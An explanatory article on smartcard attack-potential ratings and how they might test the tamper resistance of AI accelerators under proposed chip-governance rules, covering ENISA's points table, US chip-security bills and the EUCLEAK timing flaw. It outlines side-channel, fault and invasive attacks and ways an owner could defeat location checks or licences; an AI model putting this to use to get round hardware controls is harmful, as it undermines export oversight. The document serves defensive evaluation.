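# Smartcard Attack Ratings and the Tamper Resistance of AI Accelerators

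## How chips are certified against physical attack, and what an AI accelerator would need protected

Smartcard attack ratings measure the effort needed to break the security chip in a bank card, passport or similar device when the attacker has physical possession of the chip. A licensed laboratory attacks the chip and scores each attack it finds by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment required. It then checks each attack's total, called the attack potential, against a threshold. A higher total means a harder attack. European certification bodies have relied on these scores for about two decades, and the European Union now includes them in its own certification scheme.

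AI accelerators are the processors that train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Their makers have had little reason to defend them against the people who buy them. Proposals to govern AI through its hardware would give them a reason, because the chip would have to prove where it is, count the work it does, or stop without a valid licence, and some owners would want to defeat these functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists tamper resistance among the open challenges, and the attackers may include states. Smartcard evaluation is the obvious place to look for a test, since laboratories have long used it on chips whose holders may attack them.

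### The parties to an evaluation

The rules come from the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of products ranging from firewalls to chips. The developer writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against whom, and by which functions. The security target also defines the target of evaluation (TOE), the exact product or part of a product that the certificate covers. Buyers can easily overlook that the certificate does not cover circuits outside the TOE, even those on the same piece of silicon.

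An evaluation laboratory, known in Europe as an ITSEF, reads the design documents and attacks samples of the chip. The developer usually pays for this. The certification body, normally a government agency such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate.

The level of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, determines how hard the laboratory tries to attack the product. At the lowest level, the laboratory looks up publicly known weaknesses and tests for them. At higher levels, it analyses the design in more depth and assumes a stronger attacker. At AVA_VAN.5, a smartcard passes only if every attack path found scores at least 31 points. The AVA_VAN level is the relevant figure for physical attack, but vendors tend to advertise the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which summarises the whole package of checks. EAL4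 on its own includes only AVA_VAN.3, so card makers commonly add AVA_VAN.5 and call the result "EAL4+".

Smartcards are also certified in layers. The chip maker first certifies the bare chip, and the card vendor then certifies its software running on that chip, reusing the earlier results. For the second step, the laboratory may receive open samples, which are test copies with some protections missing. *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, a set of slides by Merle, technical manager of the French laboratory CESTI Leti, describes two kinds: chips loaded with test software that has no security features, and chips loaded with secrets the evaluator already knows. The evaluator can use these to tune the equipment and quickly find out whether an attack on part of a key has worked. Only the developer can provide this help, so a laboratory that buys a GPU on the open market starts well behind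 one that has Nvidia's cooperation.

### From an industry group to European rules

The Common Criteria leave much to the laboratory's judgement. Tony Boswell, who began evaluating products in 1987 at one of the first British government-approved facilities, described this problem in an abstract for the *Workshop on Physical Attacks* at CARDIS, a smartcard research conference. He wrote that generic requirements give every evaluation the same structure but are less helpful for getting consistent results from different laboratories over the years. They also don't establish whether a laboratory is trying attacks close to the state of the art.

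The smartcard industry filled the gap itself, through an informal group called the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI). Merle's slides, presented on the group's behalf, list chip makers, card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers as members. The members wanted comparable results and their own points table. One of Merle's reasons was that smartcard attacks were evolving extremely quickly, with heavy research on both attack and defence. Another was that a powerful attack on a smartcard is not necessarily costly, so a scale based largely on expense would rate it wrongly.

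ISCI's work on attacks then moved under the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL), a set of shared guides from the European certification bodies, and the group became the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup, or JHAS. The parent body is SOG-IS, an agreement under which European governments recognise each other's certificates. The trade association Eurosmart runs JHAS today. Its *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes an industry-led group of certification bodies, laboratories, developers and end users, with a director from STMicroelectronics, which makes security chips. Chip makers therefore help decide how many points an attack on their own products receives. Competitors and government bodies also take part, which provides some check on this, but outsiders cannot easily inspect it.

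JHAS publishes its points table but keeps its detailed catalogue of attacks confidential. Eurosmart's *Response to the Public Consultation* on the revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act argues that such catalogues hold highly sensitive information, including attack methods, and must stay protected. That is reasonable for products like passports, which stay in use for up to ten years and which nobody can patch quickly. But it leaves companies outside the group without the worked examples, which, according to Merle, show evaluators what a standard attack should score. Most designers of AI accelerators would start in that position.

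Evaluators can learn only part of the skill from documents. According to IPA's *JISEC-Evaluation and Certification[Hardware]*, Japan's certification body trained its staff in hardware vulnerability analysis at European laboratories. It is now helping to develop sample smartcards to test whether a laboratory can carry out the attacks.

The European Union has since taken over the ratings for its own certification scheme, the EUCC, which is based on the Common Criteria and succeeds the national schemes that worked together under SOG-IS. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, first published *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) in January 2024 as a supporting document for the scheme, with credit to ISCI and JHAS. ENISA lists version 2 as the applicable text since 16 December 2025. The document covers "a smartcard or similar device", a description that fits a small key-storing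 block inside a GPU better than a whole GPU.

No European certification scheme exists specifically for AI products. Eurosmart calls the EUCC the EU's only operational scheme and names AI among the fields that need one. It also wants penetration testing, in which the laboratory attacks the product, to remain mandatory at the "high" assurance level, and it objects to softer wording such as "where relevant". Its members make and test certified products, so they have a commercial stake in that rule, but a certificate is weak evidence that a product resists physical attack if nobody has tried to attack it.

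### Three families of attack

A side-channel attack recovers a secret by measuring a chip as it runs, without altering it. Transistors draw current when they switch, and how many switch depends on the data, so a recording of power use or electromagnetic emission carries a faint trace of the key. Running time can also leak information about the key. A single recording is usually too noisy, so attackers collect many, guess a small piece of the key, and keep the guess that best matches the recordings. Guessing piece by piece makes the attack practical because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, but an attacker who can test each of its 16 bytes separately has only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses to compare. Designers add noise or split each secret into random shares so that no single signal depends on the whole secret.

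Fault injection disturbs a running chip to cause an error that an attacker can exploit. A dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse near the package or a laser pulse on bare silicon can make a processor skip an instruction or misread a value. The attacker can use such errors to make the chip accept unsigned firmware or to extract a secret key. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that one faulty signature from a common way of computing RSA can reveal the private key. The disturbance has to hit the right place at the right moment, and most of the work goes into finding them. Repeating the attack afterwards may be quick. Designers protect chips by adding voltage and light sensors and by running sensitive calculations twice.

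Invasive attacks open the chip and work on the circuit directly. The attacker removes the package and perhaps some of the chip's layers, then images the wiring under an electron microscope or places a fine needle on an internal wire to read its signal. A focused ion beam, a machine that removes and deposits material at a very small scale, can cut the wire to a sensor or add a new connection. The equipment is expensive and the work destroys some samples, but what the attacker learns about the layout applies to every other chip of the same design. To defend against these attacks, security chips often have a mesh of fine wires over the surface, which they check for breaks, and they encrypt their memory.

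In practice, these families of attack overlap and can be combined. A laser attack requires opening the package but not touching the circuit, so some writers call it semi-invasive. Christophe Giraud of the card maker Oberthur Technologies told the CARDIS workshop that combined attacks could recover a key even from software defended against both side channels and faults. He also said that some chips leaked in ways that forced a complete rewrite of the defences.

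### An accelerator beside a smartcard

A modern accelerator is a package of several chips. One or more processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, sit in the middle, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. A thin wiring layer underneath, such as a silicon interposer, connects these parts. The package sits on a circuit board with its power regulators, under a heat sink or cold plate. A processor die also contains the root of trust, a small block that holds the chip's identity key and checks the first code the chip runs. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had one since at least the Hopper generation of 2022.

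The comparison below uses Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the class of chip that Congress now wants to keep from China. The Blackwell figures are published by Nvidia or calculated from those it publishes, and the smartcard figures are typical values.

| | Smartcard chip | Nvidia Blackwell accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | A few square millimetres, rarely more than 25 | About 1,600 square millimetres |
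| Dies in the package | One | Two processor dies and eight memory stacks, each of eight or more dies |
| Power | At most about 0.3 watts | About 1,000 watts |
| Firmware | One small operating system, often under a megabyte | Tens of megabytes, spread over many embedded controllers |
| Price | Around a dollar, up to a few dollars | $30,000 to $40,000 |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave that price range in 2024. The next generation, Rubin, also has two very large dies but raises the transistor count from 208 billion to 336 billion.

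These differences affect both how an accelerator can be protected and how it can be evaluated. A smartcard designer can cover the whole chip with a mesh and sensors because it is tiny and exists to keep secrets. On an accelerator, the same measures would compete with computing circuits for area and have to withstand a thousand watts of heat and sharp swings in current. Evaluators can read all of a card's software, but doing the same for a GPU would be a major undertaking. Testing can also ruin samples, and while ten card chips cost a laboratory very little, ten Blackwells cost $300,000 or more. Real attackers would have to pay for chips too, so the price is partly a defence. It is harder to judge from dimensions alone how much the stacked memory and bulky package would hinder an attacker.

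### What governance features would need protected

The identity key comes first because almost everything else depends on it. It is a private key, different in every chip, that the chip uses to sign statements about itself. These signed statements, called attestations, let a remote party verify which chip is responding and what firmware it runs. Anyone who copies the key out of the chip can sign the same statements on an ordinary computer, and the remote party cannot tell the difference.

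Location checks depend on keeping the chip's signing key secret. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than *d* = *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The true distance is normally much shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and signing takes time. However, the check only locates the device that holds the key, so an owner who has extracted the key from a GPU in Shenzhen can use a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for it.

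O'Gara and colleagues discuss reports of how much computation a chip has done, and the components they consider include secure meters and monotonic counters, which can only go up. These counters raise a different problem, because the number they hold need not be secret, but the chip's owner may try to freeze it, wind it back, or route work around it. Bank cards have long faced a smaller version of this problem, because they count wrong PIN entries and a thief wants to keep that count at zero.

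Licences combine the two problems. Under the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a high-performance chip would operate only with a valid licence. The chip would check that the issuer's signature is genuine, that the licence is meant for this chip, and that it has not expired. The key for verifying the signature is public, so it doesn't need to be kept secret, but an attacker who replaced it could forge licences. An owner could also try to turn back the clock or counter to keep an old licence valid, or use a well-timed fault to flip the chip's final yes-or-no decision. O'Gara and colleagues also consider encrypted links that could limit how many accelerators work together, and the keys for those links would need protection too.

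Much of the smartcard tradition concerns stolen keys, but an accelerator's owner could make the chip ignore a licence without extracting any keys. A rating for an accelerator would therefore have to cover integrity at least as much as secrecy.

Having many chips to attack helps the defender. Frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 top-end chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues. If each chip has its own key and the attack, once worked out, takes a day per chip, one workbench would need about 274 years to get through 100,000 of them. A smuggler with a few hundred chips would have much less work to do, and the protection is lost if a physical attack on one chip exposes a flaw that software can exploit on all the others.

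### The law in December 2026

American lawmakers have concentrated on verifying where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of enactment, and would have required licence holders to tell the government about any tampering they learned of. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

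The U.S. House's later *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, allows a wider range of methods. Its "chip security mechanism" may be a ping-based location check, a periodic on-site audit, or a written assurance from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. The text does not direct the Commerce Department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to require a kill switch. An exporter might therefore comply through periodic on-site audits, without any tamper resistance in the chip.

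Both versions do order a study of tampering. The department would have to examine methods of preventing it, assess how easily someone could defeat those methods, and estimate what it would cost to do so "at-scale". The cost estimate is the closest either text comes to an attack rating, because it also measures the attacker's effort. But it is an estimate for a report to Congress, so there is no passing score and no laboratory has to try the attack.

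Industry accounts conflict on whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review*. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Nvidia can locate a chip whose owner cooperates, it may not be able to locate one whose owner has opened it up.

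On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed the same day to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and describes the Act as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

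Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This is a condition of doing business with Nvidia and does not test how well the chip would withstand physical attack in a laboratory. Neither version of the Chip Security Act sets a minimum score for resistance to physical attack, and no accelerator vendor appears to hold a certificate that includes such a score.

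## The rating table at work: one laser attack on a chip in three packages

ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) contains the points table that European laboratories now use and a worked example in which the same laser attack hits the same vulnerable chip in three packages. It is version 2 of the EUCC document and closely follows the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gave version 2 legal force on 29 December 2025 for new certifications of smartcards and similar devices at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. Certifications already under way can finish under the older version.

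To score an attack, the evaluator chooses one level for each factor, first for identification and then for exploitation, and adds up all the points.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
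| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert in one field | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ | 9 | * |
| Access to samples | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Package preparation (extra points under access) | Low | 0 | 0 |
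| | Medium | 1 | 2 |
| | High | 2 | 4 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

The asterisk stands for "not practical", meaning that the attack would be useless to a real attacker. A single asterisk gives the attack a High rating whatever the other rows contain. The evaluator can also give an asterisk for the time, the knowledge, the number of samples or the need for a known secret.

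The total falls into one of five bands. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016), a tutorial from the French agency ANSSI, pairs each band with an AVA_VAN level.

| Total points | Attackers the product resists | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | AVA_VAN.1 |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

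Every attack that works must score at least the band's minimum, as with the 31-point threshold for smartcards. Lomne gives the trusted platform module, a security chip found in many PCs, as an example of a product that needs only 25 points.

### Two phases, one total

O'Donoghue (2026) compares the smartcard table with the general Common Criteria method in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a set of slides from an industry body that writes standards for secure chips. O'Donoghue complains that evaluators now apply the smartcard table to products it was not designed for. The general method gives each attack a single score, and time alone can add 19 points to it. The smartcard table gives at most 6 points for the time spent working out an attack and 10 for the time spent repeating it.

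Card issuers want the two phases rated separately because the first break can take much more effort than the thousandth. A skilled team may need months to develop an attack, but once someone posts a script online, an amateur may need only an afternoon per card. Issuers need both figures to estimate how much fraud to expect.

Identification covers all the work up to a convincing demonstration, including building any test equipment. If an experiment reveals only part of a key, the evaluator has to consider how an attacker would get the rest. The phase ends with a written script, which for a fault attack would include where and when to disturb the chip. Exploitation assumes a different attacker, who has the script and another sample of the product. ENISA calls this complete sharing a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not want to give each other their methods. Laboratories often estimate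 the exploitation phase without carrying it out in full.

The two phases use different point scales. Work that takes between an hour and a day earns 1 point in the first attack and 3 in a repeat, while using more than 100 samples earns 3 points in the first attack and 6 in a repeat. Expertise and inside knowledge mostly earn fewer points in exploitation, because the script supplies much of what the second attacker would otherwise have to know. A defence that makes every repetition slow or expensive therefore scores well, and a government worried about thousands of smuggled accelerators would also want that kind of defence.

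However, the final score adds the points for both phases, on the grounds that together they make up the complete attack. An attack with 22 points for identification and 9 for exploitation gets the same 31 as one with 12 and 19. The first is much more useful to a smuggler with a warehouse of chips because, although it is harder to develop, it is easier to repeat. Anyone using the ratings for accelerators would want to see both subtotals.

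If every unit shares a master key and the attacker extracts it during identification, the script can include the key, and nobody has to attack a second chip. The evaluator therefore awards no exploitation points. In one of Lomne's examples, an attacker uses a focused ion beam to get past a security chip's protective shield and then probes the wires that carry its instructions. The attack earns 22 points for identification and 16 for exploitation, and the total of 38 is well within the High range. If the same work had exposed a shared master key, the score would be 22 and the chip would fail. The identity keys in accelerator proposals differ from chip to chip, so they don't have this problem, but a firmware key common to a whole generation of GPUs would have it.

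### How an evaluator picks the levels

Elapsed time means the time a real attacker would need, which may be longer than the laboratory spent. The level for more than four months requires a calculation of how the effort grows, based on measurements rather than intuition or a lucky success.

Whether an attack takes too long to be practical depends on how people use the product. ENISA describes a card with its own individual key, which the issuer deactivates within days of a reported loss, so a thief who needs a week to extract the key gains nothing. If the card holds a key for the whole system, an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile. ENISA suggests a general limit of three to five years, about the time it takes to replace a generation of cards. A server can stop trusting an accelerator's identity key once someone reports the chip missing, but the key of a smuggled chip that nobody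 reports stays useful for as long as the chip is worth running.

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings as the tool's manual describes. An expert can invent an attack or adapt a published one to a new target. Operating a focused ion beam also counts as expert work, even for a routine job. When an attack requires several skills, the evaluator normally takes the highest level. "Multiple expert" is for attacks that need experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

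A developer earns points in the knowledge row by keeping its design secret, and gets none if it publishes the design. Restricted information goes to other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, while sensitive information stays with particular teams. Critical and critical+ information has stronger physical and computer security, and only a few individuals know anything classed as critical+. The developer has to show that its sites protect the material. In Lomne's tutorial, a non-public datasheet is restricted, a design description is sensitive, source code is critical, and hardware source code belongs to the level now called critical+.

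Hardware source code contributes 9 of the 38 points in Lomne's probing attack. For someone who already had the files from an earlier theft, the attack would in effect rate 29 points, below the 31 needed for High. An attacker without the files could study the chip itself, and the extra months would bring the total back to at least 31. The rating therefore partly measures how hard it is to steal the design. That is reasonable when the attacker is a criminal group targeting bank cards, but it may overstate the chip's resistance to a state intelligence service.

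### How many samples are too many

An attack may need several samples because it works only some of the time, destroys chips, or combines information from different copies. ENISA tells evaluators to consider what samples cost as well as how many the attack needs. But the points depend only on the number, so nine accelerators at $30,000 each score zero points, the same as nine bank-card chips.

Above a certain number of samples, the attack counts as not practical and therefore as High. The limit depends on *n*, the number of units the maker expects to produce:

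- Identification: the smaller of 2,000 and *n* / (1 + (log₁₀ *n*)²), rounded down
- Exploitation: the smaller of 500 and *n* / (1 + (log₁₀ *n*)³), rounded down

ENISA calculates the limits for a product with 20,000 units. The logarithm of 20,000 is about 4.30. Its square is about 18.5, so the identification limit is 20,000 / 19.5, or 1,025 samples. Its cube is about 79.6, so the exploitation limit is 20,000 / 80.6, or 248 samples. The idea is that an attacker cannot quietly collect a large share of a small production run. At 1,000 units, the limits drop to 100 and 35.

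The fixed caps apply above production runs of roughly 45,000 units for identification and 53,000 for exploitation. For products made in larger numbers, including mainstream AI accelerators, the limits are therefore 2,000 and 500. An attack that used up 600 accelerators to break one would count as High, which seems right, since the attacker would lose far more computing power than the attack could unlock.

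### What the attacker's tools cost

Price is the main guide to the equipment level. A tool that costs up to €10,000 is standard, one between €10,000 and €200,000 is specialised, and anything above €200,000 is bespoke. These prices are for individual machines, new or refurbished, not for the whole attack.

Standard equipment includes voltage-glitching stations, ordinary computers and simple oscilloscopes. Laser workstations, electromagnetic pulse tools and microprobing stations are specialised, while the best focused ion beams and electron microscopes are bespoke. ENISA also lists a "high-end GPU card" as standard equipment, although a Blackwell accelerator's price alone would make it specialised. Availability can also change the level. An evaluator may decide that an expensive machine is no longer bespoke if attackers can rent it by the day.

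Using two similar specialised benches, such as one for side channels and one for faults, adds 1 point. If the benches are clearly different and serve distinct steps of the attack, the evaluator rates them together as bespoke.

ENISA adds that bespoke equipment "should lead to a moderate attack potential as a minimum", which means at least 25 points. The equipment row gives only 5 + 6 = 11 points, but other rows usually supply the rest. Machines like these need an expert operator, which adds 5 + 4 = 9 points, and if each phase takes between a day and a week, time adds another 6, for a total of 26. If each phase took less than a day, the total would be 24, one point below the stated minimum. ENISA offers no extra points to close such a gap, so the evaluator would have to reconsider the levels or settle the matter with the certification body.

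### The laser attack line by line

In ENISA's example, a chip has a weakness that a laser can exploit. For example, a pulse of light can make it skip an authentication check. The three versions are hypothetical. In the comparison below, the first number in each pair is for identification and the second is for exploitation.

| Factor | Bare die | Package-on-package | Chip-on-chip |
|---|---|---|---|
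| Elapsed time | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Expertise | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Number of samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Package preparation | 0 + 0 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 4 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase subtotals | 8 + 10 | 9 + 12 | 10 + 14 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Band | Basic | Enhanced-basic | Enhanced-basic |

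Setting up the laser and getting the attack to work takes between a week and a month, which adds 3 points. Repeating the attack takes less than a week and adds 4. A proficient attacker can manage both phases (2 + 2) with public information (0 + 0) and fewer than ten samples (0 + 0). The laser bench counts as specialised equipment in each phase (3 + 4), and the attacker needs no open samples. The attack scores 18 in total on a bare die or a chip in a thin package that dissolves easily.

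In the package-on-package version, a second package sits on top of the one that holds the target. The target die lies between two small circuit boards, and resin fills the gaps. The attacker has to remove the upper package and get through the upper board without damaging the die, and will probably ruin a few samples while learning how. But the target still works without the upper package. ENISA rates this as medium effort, which adds 3 points (1 + 2) and brings the total to 21.

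The chip-on-chip version is harder because the target chip depends on the other chip. The two are glued together and linked by closely spaced, fast connections. An attacker who separates them must reconnect them through an interface board, which is difficult because of the spacing and signal timing. ENISA expects the attacker to destroy many samples. The high effort level adds 2 + 4 points, for a total of 24. Of the three packages, this one is closest to an accelerator with HBM.

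The hardest package adds 6 points, which still leaves this attack one point short of Moderate and 7 points short of High. The exception is a package that no known method can remove without destroying the chip. ENISA mentions some ceramic compounds that might qualify, and an evaluator could then call the attack not practical. Otherwise, the package alone is not enough for a vulnerable chip to get an AVA_VAN.5 certificate.

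The package can still determine whether a better-defended chip passes. Suppose the chip's own defences meant that both phases needed an expert and that working out the attack took more than a month. The attack would score 25 on a bare die, the lowest Moderate total, and 31 in the chip-on-chip package, enough for the chip to pass.

Cheaper tools could instead lower the scores. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser based processor hacking* reports that the best commercial laser stations cost up to $150,000 and workable cheaper ones as little as $10,000, and that two hackers plan to release a design costing about $500. If standard equipment were enough for ENISA's attack, each total would fall by 4 points, to 14, 17 and 20, and the bare die would get no rating. A cheap laser may not be precise enough for a particular chip, so an evaluator would have to test it before lowering the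 score.

### Why the package adds so little

However difficult a package is to open, package points are available only if the developer includes the package in the TOE and claims that it contributes to security.

The appendix to the rating document describes the three preparation levels. Low effort covers most smartcards and ordinary plastic packages, which standard chemical or mechanical methods can remove. Medium effort means a fairly high risk of fatally damaging the chip. Examples include a package-on-package with a glued board, a resin that needs special chemistry, or bonding wires that take more than a week to trace. High effort covers tightly connected chips and packages with an active protective mesh, which require several experts and rare custom-made tools.

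The preparation points replace all other points for opening the package. This is why, in the chip-on-chip example, the evaluator records fewer than ten samples and only a proficient attacker, even though the attacker ruins many samples. ENISA's rule prevents double counting, but it also gives a lot of work only 6 points. If an evaluator entered multiple experts and bespoke tools in the ordinary rows for both phases, expertise would rise from 4 points to 13 and equipment from 7 to 11, raising the bare-die score from 18 to 31. This calculation is not part of the official method, and it tends to overstate the package's protection, because an attacker with a good script may not need the same experts again. Still, it suggests that package points have a low maximum partly because of how the table counts the work.

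The 4 exploitation points are also conditional. If the second attacker doesn't have to redo the reverse engineering, the points apply only when the rest of the attack still needs specialised equipment or better.

ENISA admits that methods for preparing packages and judging their difficulty are less mature than side-channel or fault testing, and it expects to revise the appendix if needed. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) already had an appendix with the same headings. Countries have not agreed on which removal methods count as standard, so the laboratory and the certification body decide case by case. Two competent laboratories could therefore place the same unusual package at different levels, and moving from medium to high adds 3 points.

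Skill and information can add more points than the package. Lomne gives 27 points to a laser attack on a bank card's authentication, 9 more than ENISA's example, with the same points for time and equipment. The extra points are for needing an expert during identification (3), a restricted datasheet (2) and an open sample (4). In *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, slides presented on behalf of JHAS, Schröder gives 23 points to another fault attack with the same time and equipment points. The 5 points above ENISA's example are for an expert and some restricted knowledge of the card's commands. The scores should differ because the targets do, but they also depend heavily on whether the evaluator thinks the attack needs an expert or a competent technician with a manual.

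### Scoring an attack that used open samples

Open samples help a laboratory most when the finished product disables itself on detecting an attack. To find a weak spot with a laser, the evaluator may have to try thousands of combinations of position, timing and energy. On finished cards, that search would use up one sample after another. With an open sample, the evaluator can map the weak spots without disabling it, then make a much more targeted attack on the real product.

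A real attacker would first have to obtain such a sample, and the points reflect how closely the developer guards it. A sample available to anyone who signs a non-disclosure agreement is worth 2 points. One that the developer supplies only in limited numbers under strict contracts is worth 5, and one that normally never leaves the developer is worth 9. Lending samples to a licensed laboratory for the evaluation doesn't change their level. The points apply only to identification, because the second attacker has to succeed on an ordinary product. Lomne's 2016 table gave 4 and 6 points for the two higher levels, so three of his five examples would each gain a point today, but none of those three would reach 31.

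An evaluator who has used open samples must calculate the score twice. One calculation covers what the laboratory did and adds the points for the samples. The other estimates what an attacker would need using only ordinary products. The lower total normally counts, because a real attacker would take the easier route.

Suppose a laboratory works out a laser attack in three weeks with a few chips and a sensitive open sample. That earns 3 points for time, none for access and 5 for the sample, or 8 in all. Without the open sample, the work might take two months and 50 chips, for 5 + 2 = 7 points. If the other rows are equal, the evaluator uses the second, lower total. Without this rule, a developer could add up to 9 points to an attack's score just by lending the laboratory a closely guarded sample. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and wants further analysis if they aren't.

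The lower total does not count if the attack would be impossible in practice without the sample. If the sample also isn't public, and the developer formally states that users cannot reach the relevant function on products in the field, the rating becomes "not practical". The attack then counts as High even though it worked in the laboratory. That can be fair, since for some attacks the attacker must first learn a chip's signals from a copy whose secrets they know, and such a copy may not be available. But it makes the result depend heavily on the developer's statement, and the product must be reassessed for certification if the developer changes that statement.

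An attacker can sometimes use a related product as a substitute. ENISA uses the term "sibling product" for a product on the market that shares features with the target but has fewer protections or more functions switched on. The developer must analyse this possibility, and the evaluator adjusts the points for the open sample if a suitable sibling exists. A gaming GPU that shared its root of trust with a data-centre accelerator could be a sibling, and would be far cheaper to practise on.

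### Three months of testing

ENISA's guideline for testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 is about three person-months, in addition to the earlier vulnerability analysis. For a card built on an already certified chip, it is one to three person-months. The figure varies with the number of cryptographic services and interfaces, and a laboratory can depart from it if it explains why to the certification body. A large accelerator has many more interfaces than a card, so three person-months would cover a much smaller share of it.

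The developer sees the proposed ratings before certification and can challenge them. If the developer disputes an estimate, the laboratory may have to run more tests, which must not replace any of the planned attacks or other work. If the two sides cannot agree, the certification body decides.

A chip can also lose points after it has passed, without any change to the chip itself. When a laboratory invents a new kind of attack, the time and expertise spent inventing it earn points at first. Certification bodies later agree on a date after which the attack counts as established, and from then on evaluators award no points for its development. The rating also leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and three person-months is a short time to find one.

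## A side-channel flaw that certified chips carried for years

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a serious weakness in certified chips that went unnoticed for 14 years. Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, extracted the secret signing key from a YubiKey, a small USB device for logging in to websites. The YubiKey stored the signing key in an Infineon secure element certified at AVA_VAN.5. Infineon is one of the largest makers of such chips.

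### Why the running time gives away the key

The YubiKey signs with ECDSA, a standard signature method that uses elliptic curves. The chip holds a private key *d*. For each signature it picks a new random number *k*, called the nonce, and derives a public value *r* from it. It then calculates the other half of the signature:

*s* = *k*⁻¹ × (*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *N*

Here *h* is a short fingerprint of the message and *N* is a public constant. The term *k*⁻¹ is the modular inverse of *k*, the number whose product with *k* leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *N*. Rearranging the equation gives the private key:

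*d* = *r*⁻¹ × (*s* × *k* − *h*) mod *N*

An observer can know everything on the right except *k*, so a single leaked nonce reveals the private key.

Infineon's code calculated the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a chain of divisions with remainders. The number of divisions and the time each one takes depend on the number being inverted. Modulo 31, for example, inverting 15 takes two divisions, while inverting 12 takes five, with quotients 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Anyone who knew those quotients could work backwards to 31/12 and recover the 12. Timing each division reveals only part of each quotient, but Roche found that a computer search could fill in the rest. Constant-time code avoids this problem because its duration does not depend on the secret.

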